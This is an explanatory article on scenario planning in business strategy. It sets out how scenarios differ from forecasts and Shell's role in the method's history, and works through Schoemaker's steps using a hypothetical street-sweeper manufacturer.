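# Scenario planning: how it works, what Schoemaker prescribes, and whether it improves judgement

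## What scenario planning is and when to use it instead of a forecast

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions whose results depend on a future that nobody can predict well. A planning team writes a few contrasting scenarios, then tests a decision against all of them. Each scenario is an internally consistent description of how the outside world might develop, usually over several years, including how it gets there. A forecast, by contrast, estimates what will happen or how likely an outcome is.

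Scholars have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what "scenario" means. To test this, Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, searched the literature for statements beginning "a scenario is" or "scenarios are". They found 405 and kept the 77 that defined the term. Most of these describe a plausible story about the future, shaped by outside forces and belonging to a set of meaningfully different stories. The definitions largely agree, but Spaniol and Rowland drew mainly on one school of practice, whose members might be expected to agree. Since outside forces shape scenarios, a company's own choices, such as a haulage company's plan to expand abroad, belong among the strategies to test. A steep rise in foreign road tolls is beyond the company's control and can go into a scenario.

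### One fuel price, five ways of thinking about it

Suppose this haulage company must decide whether its next trucks will run on diesel or batteries, and wants to know what a litre of diesel will cost in ten years. An analyst might answer €1.80 (all figures here are hypothetical). This is a point forecast, a single best estimate of a future quantity. If asked how sure she is, she might give a 10 per cent chance of a price below €1.20, a 50 per cent chance of one below €1.80 and a 10 per cent chance of one above €2.60. These probabilities outline a probability distribution, which is also a forecast but shows how uncertain she is.

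The finance department could ask how much the price of diesel matters. If the fleet burns 4 million litres a year, every extra 10 cents per litre costs €400,000 a year. In a sensitivity analysis like this, the department changes one input, holds the rest of the plan fixed and doesn't need to judge which price is likely. The operations manager might prepare a contingency plan for one particular shock. If diesel stays above €2.50 for three months, the company will add a surcharge to its contracts and park its oldest trucks. *What Is Scenario Analysis and Contingency Planning?*, a guide for managers by the consultancy Bain, treats the two practices in its title as a single tool, but the contingency planning it describes starts from a sudden disruption and works out a response.

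A scenario writer starts by asking why diesel would be expensive or cheap, which the sensitivity analysis does not consider. In one scenario, a long war closes shipping routes. Diesel costs €2.60 a litre, but battery minerals are scarce too, and an electric truck costs twice what it does today. In another, cities ban diesel trucks, hauliers everywhere switch to electric ones, and demand for diesel falls so far that a litre costs €1.20. From the sensitivity analysis alone, the company would conclude that €2.60 is bad for a diesel fleet and €1.20 is good. The scenarios might well lead it to the opposite conclusion, because in the first it can afford only diesel trucks, and in the second its diesel trucks run on cheap fuel but are banned from the cities where it delivers.

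Pierre Wack led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In *Scenarios* (1985), an article about those years, he complained that most scenarios merely put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995, and that managers could do nothing with the result.

Maier and colleagues (2016), writing for environmental modellers, distinguish three approaches that they regard as complementary: anticipating the future from the best available knowledge, quantifying the uncertainty, and exploring several plausible futures. A planner with one best guess looks for the plan that does best if the guess is right, while a planner with several futures looks for one that does tolerably well in all of them. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) explains that scenarios rest on plausible assumptions, which the writer has to state, rather than on extrapolation from the past.

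### What sets the method apart

*Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) singles out three features of the method: it uses narratives, it treats uncertainty across models rather than within one, and it divides a complex future into a few discrete states. Paul Schoemaker is a decision researcher who taught at the universities of Chicago and Pennsylvania, and his version of the procedure is among the best known.

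The narrative form is the easiest to grasp. In a scenario, one development leads to another, and a reader can object to any link. A colleague who doubts that cities will ban diesel trucks can say so and give reasons, which is harder to do when a forecast gives only a figure, such as €1.20.

In the phrase uncertainty "across models", a model is any set of assumptions about what drives what. The analyst's distribution probably came from a single model, in which the price of diesel depends on the price of crude oil and the growth of the economy. She can be unsure about both inputs and still assume that hauliers will go on buying diesel. Her range then covers the uncertainty within her model but not the uncertainty about whether the model is right. The story of the city bans uses a different model, in which the price depends on regulation. Wack reproduced a real example of the problem, a 1978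 forecast of world oil demand by a well-respected oil company. The forecast included a range, but by 1984 actual demand lay far outside it.

If *n* uncertainties each have *m* discrete outcomes, and every outcome of one can occur with every outcome of the others, there are *m*ⁿ combinations. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give 4 combinations, five with three outcomes each give 243, and ten with three give 59,049. Planners at Shell's French subsidiary had trouble with only two uncertainties around 1970. They combined a large or small supply of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged French oil regime, and soon saw that working out all four futures in the detail of a normal plan would almost quadruple their work.

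A handful of scenarios can stand in for hundreds of combinations because the team needs only enough variety to show where a plan would break. Some combinations are contradictory, such as a worldwide ban on diesel trucks together with record sales of truck diesel. Many others would lead the company to the same decision. But a handful of scenarios also leaves out many possible outcomes. If all 243 combinations were equally likely, each would have a chance of about 0.4 per cent, and four of them together less than 2 per cent. It is therefore a mistake for a manager to read four scenarios as a full list of what can happen and give each a quarter of the probability.

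### Origins

The word "scenario" came from the stage and the cinema. In the 1950s the strategist Herman Kahn wrote hypothetical accounts of how a war might start and escalate while working at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military. According to one version that Spaniol and Rowland relay, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name, an old film term that Hollywood had replaced with "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making up a story more than forecasting. French officials developed a parallel practice, *la prospective*. *De Gaston Berger à la Datar* (Durance, 2012) traces it from the philosopher Gaston Berger, who conceived it at the Centre international de prospective (1955–60), to Pierre Massé at the state planning commission (1959–65) and Jérôme Monod at the regional planning agency DATAR (1963–75). *Pour mémoire* (2013),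 a French ministry's history journal, also names the planning commission and DATAR as the places where the practice entered the administration. The French planners absorbed mainly American ideas about decision science, as Andersson (2015) shows. However, *la prospective* is built around futures that people prefer, while the school that grew out of Shell's work requires only that a future be plausible.

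Shell carried the method into business. In 1965 it had introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and, according to Wack, implicitly assumed "more of the same". Oil projects have long lead times, so six years soon seemed too short. The company ran experimental studies of the year 2000, then asked a dozen of its largest businesses to look 15 years ahead. Wack, who was at the French subsidiary and knew Kahn's work, tried scenarios there. In 1971 Shell began using scenarios experimentally alongside the old system, and in 1972 it extended them to its central offices and some of its large national companies. It recommended them throughout the group only in 1973, the year of an oil shock that one of its scenarios had anticipated, and then phased out the old system. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues,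 2026) reports that other organisations followed Shell's example, and describes intuitive logics, the approach that descends from Kahn and Wack, as the standard scenario method today.

### When to use scenarios, and when a forecast will do

Schoemaker set out his procedure for managers in a 1995 article, *Scenario Planning*. He recommends the method to organisations that face high uncertainty, that have suffered costly surprises in the past, or whose leaders disagree strongly about what is coming. Repeated surprises suggest that an organisation is missing something when it looks ahead, and making the same forecast more precise is unlikely to fix that. Where leaders disagree, a single forecast forces one camp to give way, often to whoever is most senior. With several scenarios, they can work out and test each camp's view.

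Schoemaker's examples include General Motors, which in the 1970s failed to think through the consequences of the oil producers' cartel, and IBM, which a decade later missed the full impact of the personal computer. These examples, identified in hindsight, show that large companies can fail to anticipate major changes, but not how many would have anticipated them if they had written scenarios.

Wack argues, more carefully, that forecasts are dangerous because they are reasonably accurate more often than not. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they do well until the world changes, which is when a company most needs the warning. He cites a review of the leading American economic forecasters from 1970 onwards, who were quite successful for more than half the period but made large errors on four occasions. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent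 forecasters was 2.1 per cent growth for 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8 per cent.

This is decent evidence that forecasters miss turning points, but not that scenario writers catch them. Shell had been using scenarios for well over a decade when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and it did not foresee that either, as Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) acknowledge in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*. The case for scenarios has to rest on the more modest claim that a company that has thought about several futures copes better with whichever one occurs.

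Schoemaker and Phadnis also give a rough guide to choosing a tool, based on how well managers understand the situation. Their scale runs from near certainty to risk, where managers know the probabilities; uncertainty, where they can describe the outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them; ambiguity, where they do not properly understand the problem; and finally chaos. Familiar tools such as forecasts work when managers understand the situation well, and scenarios become more useful as they understand it less. Chermack and colleagues likewise find that the value of scenarios is most evident in extremely uncertain or turbulent conditions, where extrapolation and discounted cash-flow models work less well.

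Most decisions are not like that. To order next month's diesel, the haulage company should use a forecast rather than scenarios, because it has years of price data, the horizon is short, an error costs little, and the buyer can check her record and improve. The ten-year choice of trucks differs on every count. Some decisions fall in between. *McKinsey Quarterly* describes industries such as paper and chemicals, where the main unknown is whether a competitor will build a large plant. The possible outcomes are few and clear, though nobody can say which will occur. Discrete scenarios suit these decisions, but the article also advises managers to gather information on how likely each outcome is, which is close to forecasting.

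### How to measure judgement about the future

Researchers who want to know whether scenarios improve judgement need a way to score it. Suppose the company's fuel buyer gives a confidence range each month for next month's diesel price, meaning a range she is 90 per cent sure will contain the price. After 20 months, about 18 of her ranges should have contained the true price. A count of 17 would prove little, but a count of 12, or 60 per cent, would be hard to explain by bad luck.

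Calibration is the match between those two figures. It also applies to single events, so about seven of every ten events she rates at 70 per cent should happen. She is overconfident. Overconfidence shows up as ranges that are too narrow, or probabilities that are too extreme, for the accuracy achieved. Schoemaker's 1995 article gives reasons to expect overconfidence whenever people think about change. People start from the present and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. They also give too little weight to futures that don't come easily to mind, which is called availability bias.

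Good calibration is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it by being vague. The Brier score also penalises vagueness. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not.

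Ana, Ben and Cleo each forecast ten events, of which five happen, and a lower score is better. Ana says 50 per cent every time and scores 0.25. Ben gives 80 per cent to the five events he thinks likely and 20 per cent to the other five. Four of his likely events happen and one of his unlikely ones, so he scores 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben scores better because he could tell the events apart. Cleo sorts the events exactly as Ben did but gives them 100 per cent and 0 per cent. She is wrong twice, and each error adds a full point to her total, so she averages 0.20, which is worse than Ben's score only because she was overconfident.

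### Three claims to keep apart

Supporters of scenario planning claim that it widens people's thinking and that organisations that use it get better results. Less often, they claim that it makes forecasts more accurate. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

If the fuel buyer attends a scenario workshop and then widens her 90 per cent range for the price of diesel in ten years from €1.60–2.00 to €1.20–2.60, a questionnaire that afternoon would show that her thinking has widened. Schoemaker's 1993 experiments on confidence ranges concern this kind of change. Wider ranges will make her more accurate if her earlier ones missed the true value more than one time in ten, but they would only be less informative for a colleague whose ranges already contained it nine times in ten. To find out whether accuracy has improved, a researcher has to compare the ranges with outcomes.

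Chermack and colleagues say that scenario planning does not try to predict the future, but they also say that it helps compensate for overconfidence. Researchers can test the second claim because it is partly about accuracy: overconfident people give estimated ranges that miss the true value too often.

It is harder to show that scenario planning improves a company's results. A wider range can affect the haulage company's profits only if it leads the company to buy different trucks, and wages, rivals and luck affect those profits too. A researcher could compare companies that use scenarios with companies that do not, but the ones that use them may already have been better managed.

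## Schoemaker's first four steps: scope, stakeholders, trends and uncertainties

Schoemaker's 1995 procedure has ten steps, and a team often returns to earlier ones as it learns more.

1. Set the scope: the time frame, and the products, markets, regions and technologies to cover.
2. Identify the stakeholders, meaning everyone who will feel the effects or can influence events.
3. List the trends, which will be common to every scenario.
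4. List the key uncertainties, with a few possible outcomes for each.
5. Draft the first scenarios, for example forced scenarios, with all the good outcomes in one and all the bad ones in another.
6. Check whether the drafts are consistent and plausible.
7. Develop learning scenarios, drafts that expose gaps in the team's knowledge.
8. Research those gaps.
9. Build quantitative models where they would help.
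10. Settle on decision scenarios, against which the company tests its strategies.

Schoemaker's article was still among the 50 most popular on its publisher's website more than 20 years after it appeared, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Create Your Company's Future*. Newer methods also use its opening steps. For example, Chermack and colleagues describe Smit and Moraitis's guide to valuing acquisitions and large infrastructure projects, which starts with scope, players, trends and uncertainties before turning to game theory.

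Schoemaker's worked example is a maker of street sweepers whose identity he disguised. The company has about $80 million in sales, ranks third in its market and has five decisions to make. The example includes 11 trends and five key uncertainties. These figures are Schoemaker's, but the decisions, trends and outcomes discussed below are hypothetical ones for a company of this kind.

### Step 1: time frame, scope and decisions

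The first step should produce a brief of a few lines that names a year, a boundary and the decisions at stake. The sweeper company might ask how the North American market for street sweepers could change over the next ten years. Its five decisions might be whether to build a second plant, develop a smaller machine, sell abroad, buy some of its dealers and rent out sweepers.

The team uses the decisions to judge which outside developments matter. Without them, it has no basis for choosing between the ageing of the population and the price of steel when it writes the scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis, writing in MIT Sloan Management Review, describe a water utility in a large American city whose planners wrote diverse scenarios of supply and demand. Most of the operational managers who received the scenarios did not know what to do with them, and when someone proposed a new exercise ten years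 later, few were interested. Schoemaker and Phadnis blame the utility's operational culture. A brief that named the managers' own decisions might also have helped.

Schoemaker suggests choosing a time frame by looking at the pace of technical change, product life cycles, election dates and how far ahead competitors plan. He and Phadnis add that the time frame will typically extend beyond the company's current planning horizon, and the scope beyond its current business. If the sweeper company plans three years ahead but a new plant takes three years to build and another 12 to pay for itself, a three-year scenario would end when the plant opened.

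A ten-year horizon is a compromise, long enough for cities to replace most of their sweepers and short enough for some developments to be safe assumptions. Scenarios covering only three years would look like the company's budget with small variations, because almost everything that matters to the company is settled over that period. Over 30 years, so little is settled that the managers would struggle to connect the scenarios with a decision they must make this spring.

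The geographical boundary needs the same care. RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health and the environment, tells scenario developers to define their geographical scale. If the sweeper company looks only at North America, it may overlook a European manufacturer that is about to enter the market. If it looks at the whole world, it will spend months studying countries where it will never sell anything.

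### Learning from the past without copying it

A team planning ten years ahead should study at least the past ten years. In the notes to his 1995 article, Schoemaker calls the past a "two-edged sword". It can anchor people to old trends, but it can also show them how much things vary, which can help them build broader scenarios. He observes that most companies do not plan for the kind of turmoil they witnessed over the previous decade.

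Suppose the industry sold 1,000 sweepers a year a decade ago and sells 1,220 now. An analyst who compares only these two figures finds growth of 2 per cent a year and projects sales of about 1,490 in ten years. A colleague who looks at every year in between finds that sales fell by a third when cities cut their budgets, and then recovered. He knows that sales can fall by a third and can ask what might make that happen again, though he can't predict sales in year ten any better than the first analyst can.

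Memory is a poor record of how uncertain the past was. Schoemaker cites *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had participants read about an obscure historical conflict. Those he told the outcome gave it a higher probability than those he did not tell. Managers who lived through the budget cuts will therefore tend to believe they saw them coming. The company's old plans are better evidence than their memories, because the plans show what managers expected at the time.

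Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking*, would make this a much larger part of the work. They want the team to trace the major turning points in the company's history, ask what people had expected and why they were wrong, and imagine where the company would be if the expected outcome had occurred. They welcome disagreement about causes. If one manager thinks sales fell because of a recession and another because the machines were unreliable, the two will probably disagree about the next ten years too, and the team can find out why. The argument is sensible, but Bradfield and colleagues do not test whether teams that study history this way write better scenarios.

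### Step 2: who is affected and who has influence

The team next asks who will be affected by the changes it is studying and who could cause them. It should record each stakeholder's role, interests and power, and how these have changed. The sweeper company sells to public works departments, but mayors and councils set those departments' budgets. Residents complain about noise and dust, and regulators limit both. Private contractors may take over the sweeping. Even a judge ruling on air pollution could change the whole market.

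Stakeholders' interests matter because they help to explain what stakeholders will do. Before the oil shock of 1973, Wack's team at Shell examined oil production from the point of view of each major exporting country. Some could not usefully spend much more than they already earned, so they had little reason to pump more oil, however much the importing countries wanted it.

A poor stakeholder list names customers, suppliers and competitors but leaves out what each of them wants. It also tends to include only people the company already deals with. The team may not notice these problems until it starts writing the scenarios. If a scenario has cities doubling their spending on clean streets, the team should be able to name someone on the list who would want this and could get it through a council. If it can't, either the list or the scenario is wrong.

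### Step 3: the trends

Schoemaker's earlier article, *When and how to use scenario planning* (1991), also follows a manufacturing company through the steps. It describes the essence of his approach as identifying relevant trends and uncertainties and combining them into consistent scenarios. All the later steps therefore build on the next two lists, which cover trends and uncertainties.

Teams usually start from a checklist of categories, such as political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal developments. According to Bradfield and colleagues, an exercise often produces more than 200 driving forces. The sweeper company's two lists have 16 entries between them, so much of the work is deciding what to leave out. RIVM advises ranking the forces by importance and by uncertainty. Forces that are important and fairly certain are candidates for the list of trends, while those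 that are important and uncertain belong in step 4. The team can drop the rest.

Each trend needs a sentence or two on how and why it affects the company. "Technology is advancing" is too vague to draw any conclusion from. "Sweepers last longer because their brushes and bearings have improved, so cities replace them less often" gives a cause and a consequence, either of which an engineer can dispute.

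The team then marks each trend as good, bad or unclear for the company's present strategy. It later does the same for every outcome of every key uncertainty. A few entries for the sweeper company might look like this:

| Development | Outcome | Effect on the company | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust limits (trend) | They tighten | Good | Cities must replace old machines |
| Durability (trend) | Sweepers last longer | Bad | Cities replace them less often |
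| Electronics (trend) | Sweepers contain more | Unclear | Prices rise, but larger rivals have more engineers |
| City equipment budgets (uncertainty) | They grow | Good | Cities buy sooner |
| | They shrink | Bad | Cities repair old machines instead |
| Who sweeps the streets (uncertainty) | Contractors take over in more cities | Unclear | Contractors wear machines out faster but demand discounts |
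| | Cities take the work back | Good | The company knows the city buyers well |

"Unclear" describes a development's effect on the company, not its likelihood. If everyone at the company is sure that sweepers will contain more electronics, that is a trend, even if they don't know whether it will help. A cut in city budgets would plainly be bad for the company, but nobody knows whether it will happen, so it is one outcome of an uncertainty.

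The marks also depend on the company's strategy. Longer-lasting machines are bad for a company that sells sweepers but may be good for one that rents them out, since it would replace its fleet less often. If the seller decides to go into rentals, it has to mark the list again. In step 5, the team uses the marks to sort outcomes into forced scenarios.

If nearly every trend on the list is good for the company, the team has probably written down the reasons for its existing plan. Entries such as "we will continue to gain market share" are worse, because they describe the company's own success, which the scenarios are supposed to question.

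### Step 4: the key uncertainties

For each key uncertainty, the team writes down a few possible outcomes and explains why the difference between them matters. Schoemaker advises keeping the outcomes simple, such as a law passing or not passing. The team should also note which uncertainties are connected, because it will need these connections when it checks its draft scenarios for consistency. For example, a recession makes cuts in city budgets more likely.

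The sweeper company can test whether an uncertainty is "key" by checking whether it could change any of the company's five decisions. Suppose the company does not know whether the price of steel will rise by 10 or 30 per cent. If all the manufacturers buy the same steel and pass the cost on to cities, the difference may not change any of the decisions, and the company can leave steel prices off its list of key uncertainties. City budgets could change at least two of the decisions, the plant and the rentals, so the company should keep them on the list.

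Outcomes need definitions that let people agree, years later, on which one occurred. "Budgets are tight" is too vague, because public works departments always describe their budgets that way. "Cities spend at least 15 per cent less on equipment, after inflation, than they do today" is much better. With only two outcomes, however, a cut of 5 per cent may fit neither. The team can add a middle outcome, which creates more combinations, or accept the gap.

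If every outcome of an uncertainty would lead to the same choice, the team has mistaken an interesting uncertainty for an important one. Another bad sign is a list that contains only uncertainties the industry has discussed for years. Schoemaker's 1995 article opens with American leaders' response to Brigadier General Billy Mitchell's proposal that aircraft could sink battleships. Newton Baker, the secretary of war, offered to stand on the bridge of a battleship while Mitchell tried. In 1921 Mitchell's bombers sank a captured German battleship in a test. Baker would not have listed air power as an uncertainty, because he was sure Mitchell was wrong.

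Companies often publish little about these choices. Wade and colleagues, whose study Chermack and colleagues summarise, examined the public reports of 24 major Australian companies that had used climate scenarios. Most gave limited detail on how they built the scenarios and what they assumed. An investor reading such a report cannot easily tell which developments the company treated as settled, so cannot judge whether it was right to do so.

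### Trend or uncertainty?

The hardest choice in the first half of the procedure is whether to call a development a trend (step 3) or an uncertainty (step 4). Schoemaker counts it as a trend only if everyone taking part agrees that it will continue throughout the time frame; otherwise it is an uncertainty. This rule is easy to apply and lets one dissenter overrule the group, but it fails when the whole group shares a mistaken belief.

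In Schoemaker's terms, leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center listed a key uncertainty as a trend, in a case that González and Heracleous studied and Chermack and colleagues summarise. In 2005 the centre's new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that allowed for commercial and international spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic and preferred to assume that their historical dominance would continue. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the team's scenarios and wrote their own. By 2020, within the 20 years, a private company, SpaceX, was flying NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. The leaders came to accept some of the team's ideas, and the centre later formed partnerships with industry.

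An error of this kind does more damage than a wrong guess about an uncertainty. If the sweeper company treats budgets as an uncertainty and wrongly guesses that they will grow, it should still have a scenario in which they shrink. But every scenario contains every trend, so when a trend reverses, all the scenarios are wrong in the same way. A strategy that did well in all of them may have done so only because they shared the mistake.

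The longer the list of trends, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. If each of the company's 11 trends has a 95 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and they are independent, the chance that all of them last is 0.95¹¹, or about 57 per cent. That leaves a 43 per cent chance that at least one will fail, even though the company would be right to feel confident about each. At 99 per cent each, the chance of at least one failure is still about 10 per cent. Real trends are not independent, as several may depend on the same cause, such as the health of city finances. That makes it less likely that at least one will fail, but more likely that several will fail together.

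Calling everything uncertain would not help, because each trend the company reclassified as an uncertainty with two outcomes would double the number of combinations. Its five uncertainties give 32 combinations, and reclassifying all 11 trends would raise that to 65,536. The scenarios would also lose the background facts they share. Readers can follow a scenario about budget cuts partly because the dust rules and the machines are the same as in the others.

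A team therefore needs more reason to call something a trend than that it has gone on for a while. Bradfield and colleagues relay four possible reasons from the scenario writer Peter Schwartz, who used the term "predetermined elements" in his 1991 list. Some things change slowly, like populations and infrastructure. Some are already in the pipeline, like the number of American teenagers in the 1990s, all of whom had been born. Some situations are constrained, as in Japan, which Schwartz thought had to export more than it imported because it had many people and few resources. And some conclusions seem inevitable, such as political gridlock in the United States when voters would accept neither higher taxes nor fewer benefits.

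Those examples have not all held up. The teenagers arrived as expected. But the American government raised taxes in 1993 and had a budget surplus by 1998, so the fiscal deadlock was not inevitable even over ten years. Japan kept its trade surplus for two decades, then ran a deficit in 2011 after an earthquake shut down nuclear power stations and forced it to import more fuel. It could afford this partly because of its large income from investments abroad. The constraint on Japan would have held in a ten-year scenario but not in a 25-year one. A physical fact such as a birth is also a better basis for a forecast than a belief about what a country or its voters will tolerate.

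Shell's planners used to say that if it has rained in the mountains, the plains will flood. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* extends the idea to trends that must eventually reverse. If cities are buying sweepers with loans that grow faster than their tax revenue, the boom in sales will end at some point. The company can treat the end of the boom as settled, but it could be two years away or nine. The company should put the date among the key uncertainties, because a plant that opens just before the boom ends is a worse investment than one that gets seven good years first.

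Two items for the sweeper company show how to choose between listing something as a trend and as a key uncertainty. The first is the tightening of dust limits. Suppose regulators have already adopted stricter limits that take effect in four years, and manufacturers are redesigning their machines. The tightening looks like a trend, but the team should still ask what could reverse it. If a party that might win the next election has promised to repeal the limits, they are a key uncertainty. If no party has, the team can list the adopted limits as a trend, though it remains uncertain whether regulators will tighten them again in year eight.

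The move from city crews to private contractors is harder to classify. Suppose contractors swept the streets in 20 per cent of cities ten years ago and do so in 35 per cent now. This belongs among the uncertainties, although it looks as steady on a chart as the dust limits and a team in a hurry would extend the line to 50 per cent. No law or physical process drives the increase. Cities hired contractors to save money, and they could change their minds if wages rose or the streets became dirty. City governments have taken contracted services back before. Had the company called the move a trend, every one of its scenarios would have supported replacing its city sales staff with a team that sells to contractors, and none would have included cities taking the work back.

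### An advertising agency and a mining company

MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of the 1995 article names two case studies: the international advertising agency Interpublic and Anglo-American Corporation in South Africa. The steps are the same in both, though the scope is very different.

Interpublic's stakeholders include the companies that advertise, the media that carry the advertisements and the people who see them. Schoemaker cites a 1991 article by Robert Blattberg and John Deighton on interactive marketing, in which a company addresses customers individually and responds to what each of them does. An agency planning in the early 1990s could reasonably have listed the falling cost of the necessary computers as a trend, and how much money advertisers would move out of mass campaigns as an uncertainty.

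For Anglo-American, Schoemaker draws on *The World and South Africa in the 1990s* (1987), a book by Clem Sunter, one of the company's executives. Sunter looked beyond the prices of gold and diamonds to the world economy and South Africa's political future. The stakeholders included a white minority government and a black majority that could not vote in national elections. The key uncertainty was whether they would negotiate. Sunter called the future that followed negotiation the High Road and the one that followed confrontation the Low Road. By 1987 apartheid had lasted almost 40 years, and a team that judged by duration alone might have listed it as a trend. Its scenarios would then have left out the 1994 election, in which South Africans of all races voted.

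## Building the scenarios and checking that they hold together

The street-sweeper company's five key uncertainties have five, three, two, three and two possible outcomes, which makes 180 combinations. If each had only two outcomes, there would be 32. Nobody could write up all 180, so in step 5 the team reduces them to a few draft scenarios, and in step 6 it checks whether those scenarios could happen.

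Schoemaker's uncertainties for the company include the value of the dollar, technological change and industry concentration (how much a few manufacturers dominate sales). The rest of this table is hypothetical.

| Key uncertainty | Possible outcomes | Good for the company | Bad for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| City equipment budgets | Deep cut, small cut, no change, small rise, large rise | Large rise | Deep cut |
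| Value of the dollar | Weak, stable, strong | Weak: imported sweepers cost more | Strong: they cost less |
| Who sweeps the streets | City crews, contractors | City crews | None (contractors are "unclear") |
| Industry concentration | Falls, stays the same, rises | Falls: the two larger rivals lose ground | Rises |
| Technological change | Slow, fast | Slow: the larger rivals have more engineers | Fast |

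### Forced scenarios

The team drafts two forced scenarios, one with everything good and one with everything bad, and does not expect to keep either. It puts contractors in the bad draft only because city crews are already in the good one.

The team starts with two extreme futures that nobody believes in, and has to find reasons to move towards less extreme ones. If it started with the future it thought most likely, it would probably stay anchored to that future and finish with three versions of it.

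Schoemaker points out an inconsistency in the good draft, where the dollar is weak and industry concentration falls. A weak dollar makes foreign sweepers more expensive in the United States and drives foreign firms out of the market, which leaves fewer manufacturers and raises concentration. The bad draft has the opposite problem. A strong dollar should bring foreign firms in and reduce concentration, but in the draft concentration rises.

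Each pairing of a dollar outcome with a concentration outcome appears in 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations. Rejecting these two pairings therefore removes 40 of the 180 and leaves 140, which is still far too many. The team has to choose, and the contradiction gives it a place to start. It can keep the causal link between the dollar and concentration and regroup the other outcomes around it. Schoemaker ended up with three scenarios for the company. With the hypothetical outcomes above, three such scenarios might be:

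| | Fewer rivals | Imports return | Patched machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| City equipment budgets | No change | Small rise | Deep cut |
| Value of the dollar | Weak | Strong | Stable |
| Who sweeps the streets | City crews | City crews | Contractors |
| Industry concentration | Rises | Falls | Stays the same |
| Technological change | Slow | Fast | Slow |

In "Fewer rivals", European manufacturers leave the American market because they can no longer match local prices. The two largest American companies take over most of their customers and, with little competition, are in no hurry to redesign their machines. The sweeper company sells more abroad but faces stronger rivals at home. In "Imports return", the Europeans arrive with small electric machines, and cities have a little more money to spend on them. In "Patched machines", cities stop buying new sweepers and hand the work to contractors,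 who run old ones for as long as they can.

Each of the three scenarios mixes good and bad conditions, which makes them more useful than the first two drafts. Almost any plan would succeed in the all-good future and fail in the all-bad one, so the company could learn little from testing its plans against those two. "Fewer rivals" favours selling abroad, while "Imports return" favours developing the smaller machine.

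### The two-by-two matrix

The other common way to reduce the combinations is to choose two uncertainties, give each two outcomes and combine them into four scenarios. Peter Schwartz popularised this two-by-two matrix in a best-selling book in 1991. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) catalogue eight types of technique with 23 variations. They call the matrix an excellent technique but regret that most practitioners do not know there are others.

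Five uncertainties make ten possible pairs, some much better than others. The dollar and industry concentration would be a poor choice, because two of the four cells would contain the contradictions the team has just rejected. City budgets and who sweeps the streets are too closely connected, since a city short of money is more likely to try contractors. The dollar and technological change look better, because either could change the company's decisions and neither obviously determines the other.

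| | Slow technological change | Fast technological change |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak dollar** | Imports are expensive, and cities go on buying familiar machines | Imports are expensive, but American truck makers sell an electric chassis that any sweeper manufacturer can use |
| **Strong dollar** | Foreign firms sell familiar machines at lower prices | Foreign firms arrive with small electric sweepers |

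The team should now test whether each cell can occur by writing a chain of events that leads to it. Three of the chains are easy to write, but the one for a weak dollar and fast change is harder, because the new machines in the other fast-change cell come from abroad. If Europe were the only source of the technology, a weak dollar would make it too expensive to import and change would be slow. The cell can occur only if the technology also has an American source, which is why it includes the truck makers. A team that cannot think of such a source should go back and choose another pair of uncertainties.

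The matrix also has no place for a stable dollar, which removes 60 of the 180 combinations. Within each cell, the three remaining uncertainties can combine in 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 ways, and the team must pick one. City budgets are among those three, and a team in a hurry may write "no change" for them in all four cells, turning a key uncertainty into a trend without discussing whether it is one.

### Three consistency checks

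In step 6, Schoemaker has the team check whether the trends fit together within the time frame, whether the outcomes fit together, and whether the stakeholders would act as the scenario describes. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, regards consistency as both a rule for constructing scenarios and part of what defines a scenario, and warns that it is not easy to achieve.

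Trends can conflict even when each looks plausible alone. Suppose the team has listed two: sweepers last longer, and the industry's sales grow by 2 per cent a year. Cities own 9,760 sweepers that last eight years each, so they replace 1,220 a year, which is what the industry sells now. If sweepers come to last ten years, cities with the same fleet will need only 976 a year. But at 2 per cent growth, sales would reach about 1,490 a year after ten years. To need that many replacements, cities would have to expand their fleet by about half, to 14,900. Unless someone can explain what the extra sweepers would be used for, the team has to drop one of the trends.

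McKinsey suggests a quick test for a single trend: project it at least 25 years ahead and ask how long it can last. If electronics make up 20 per cent of a sweeper's cost and the share rises by three percentage points a year, it will reach 50 per cent after ten years and 95 per cent after 25. The increase has to slow at some point, so the team should ask whether that could happen within its ten-year horizon.

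When the team checks outcomes, it has to distinguish impossible combinations from unusual ones. Many economists in the 1960s expected high inflation to go with low unemployment, but in 1975 American inflation and unemployment were both above 8 per cent. A planning team that had ruled out high inflation with high unemployment ten years earlier would have removed one of the futures it most needed to consider. A safer rule is to reject a pair of outcomes only if somebody can explain what would prevent it.

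A plausible reason for rejecting a combination may still be wrong. Schoemaker's argument about the dollar depends on foreign firms making their sweepers abroad. But a weak dollar also makes it cheaper for them to manufacture in the United States, so they could build plants there. After the dollar fell sharply against the yen in the mid-1980s, Japanese carmakers expanded their American production instead of leaving. If European sweeper makers did the same, a weak dollar and falling concentration could occur together. The team should therefore write down why it rejected a combination, so that a colleague can reopen the question. Kosow's other criterion for a good scenario, traceability, is based on the same idea.

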